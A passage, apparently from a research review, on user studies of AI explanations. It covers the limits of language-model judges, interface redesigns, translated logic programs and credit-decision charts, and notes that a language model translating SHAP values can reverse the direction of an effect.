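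The language-model judges' ratings would not have predicted this result. In two other subjects, game playing and sorting, the judges rated the new pipeline's explanations above hand-written templates that had helped people learn in earlier experiments. Their criteria rewarded depth and detail, which a learner with limited attention may not need. The language models dated from early 2025 or before, so newer ones might write better lessons.

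### How far a better interface can go

Redesigning the interface helped most when the material already contained what the reader needed. Every version of the mathematics solutions showed the faulty step, and both groups could reach web pages that defined a credit inquiry. A response curve contains no ranking of features, so drawing the curve more clearly cannot help a reader find one. Warnings in the interface doubled the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised, but people still missed about two-thirds of them until the system also drew on another explanation.

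Improving only the first stage has limits too. The logic programs were complete and readable, and experts had checked the translations, but most people learned no more from them than from practice. Players in the DARPA-funded strategy game had a similar problem with reward bars that accurately showed the agent's calculations.

The tasks make it hard to predict what would happen in a bank or a hospital. A student can check a mathematics solution without knowing anything about the model that wrote it, but an applicant refused credit cannot independently check the reasons given. Recognising that a chart lacks an answer is useful, but the credit experiment did not test whether people then made better decisions. Most participants were students or paid volunteers with nothing at stake.

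These experiments also did not expose readers to the translation errors that real readers face. Software produced the credit charts directly, and experts had screened the circuit explanations. But a language model that translates SHAP values can reverse the direction of an effect. A clearer layout would not correct that mistake and might make it more convincing.
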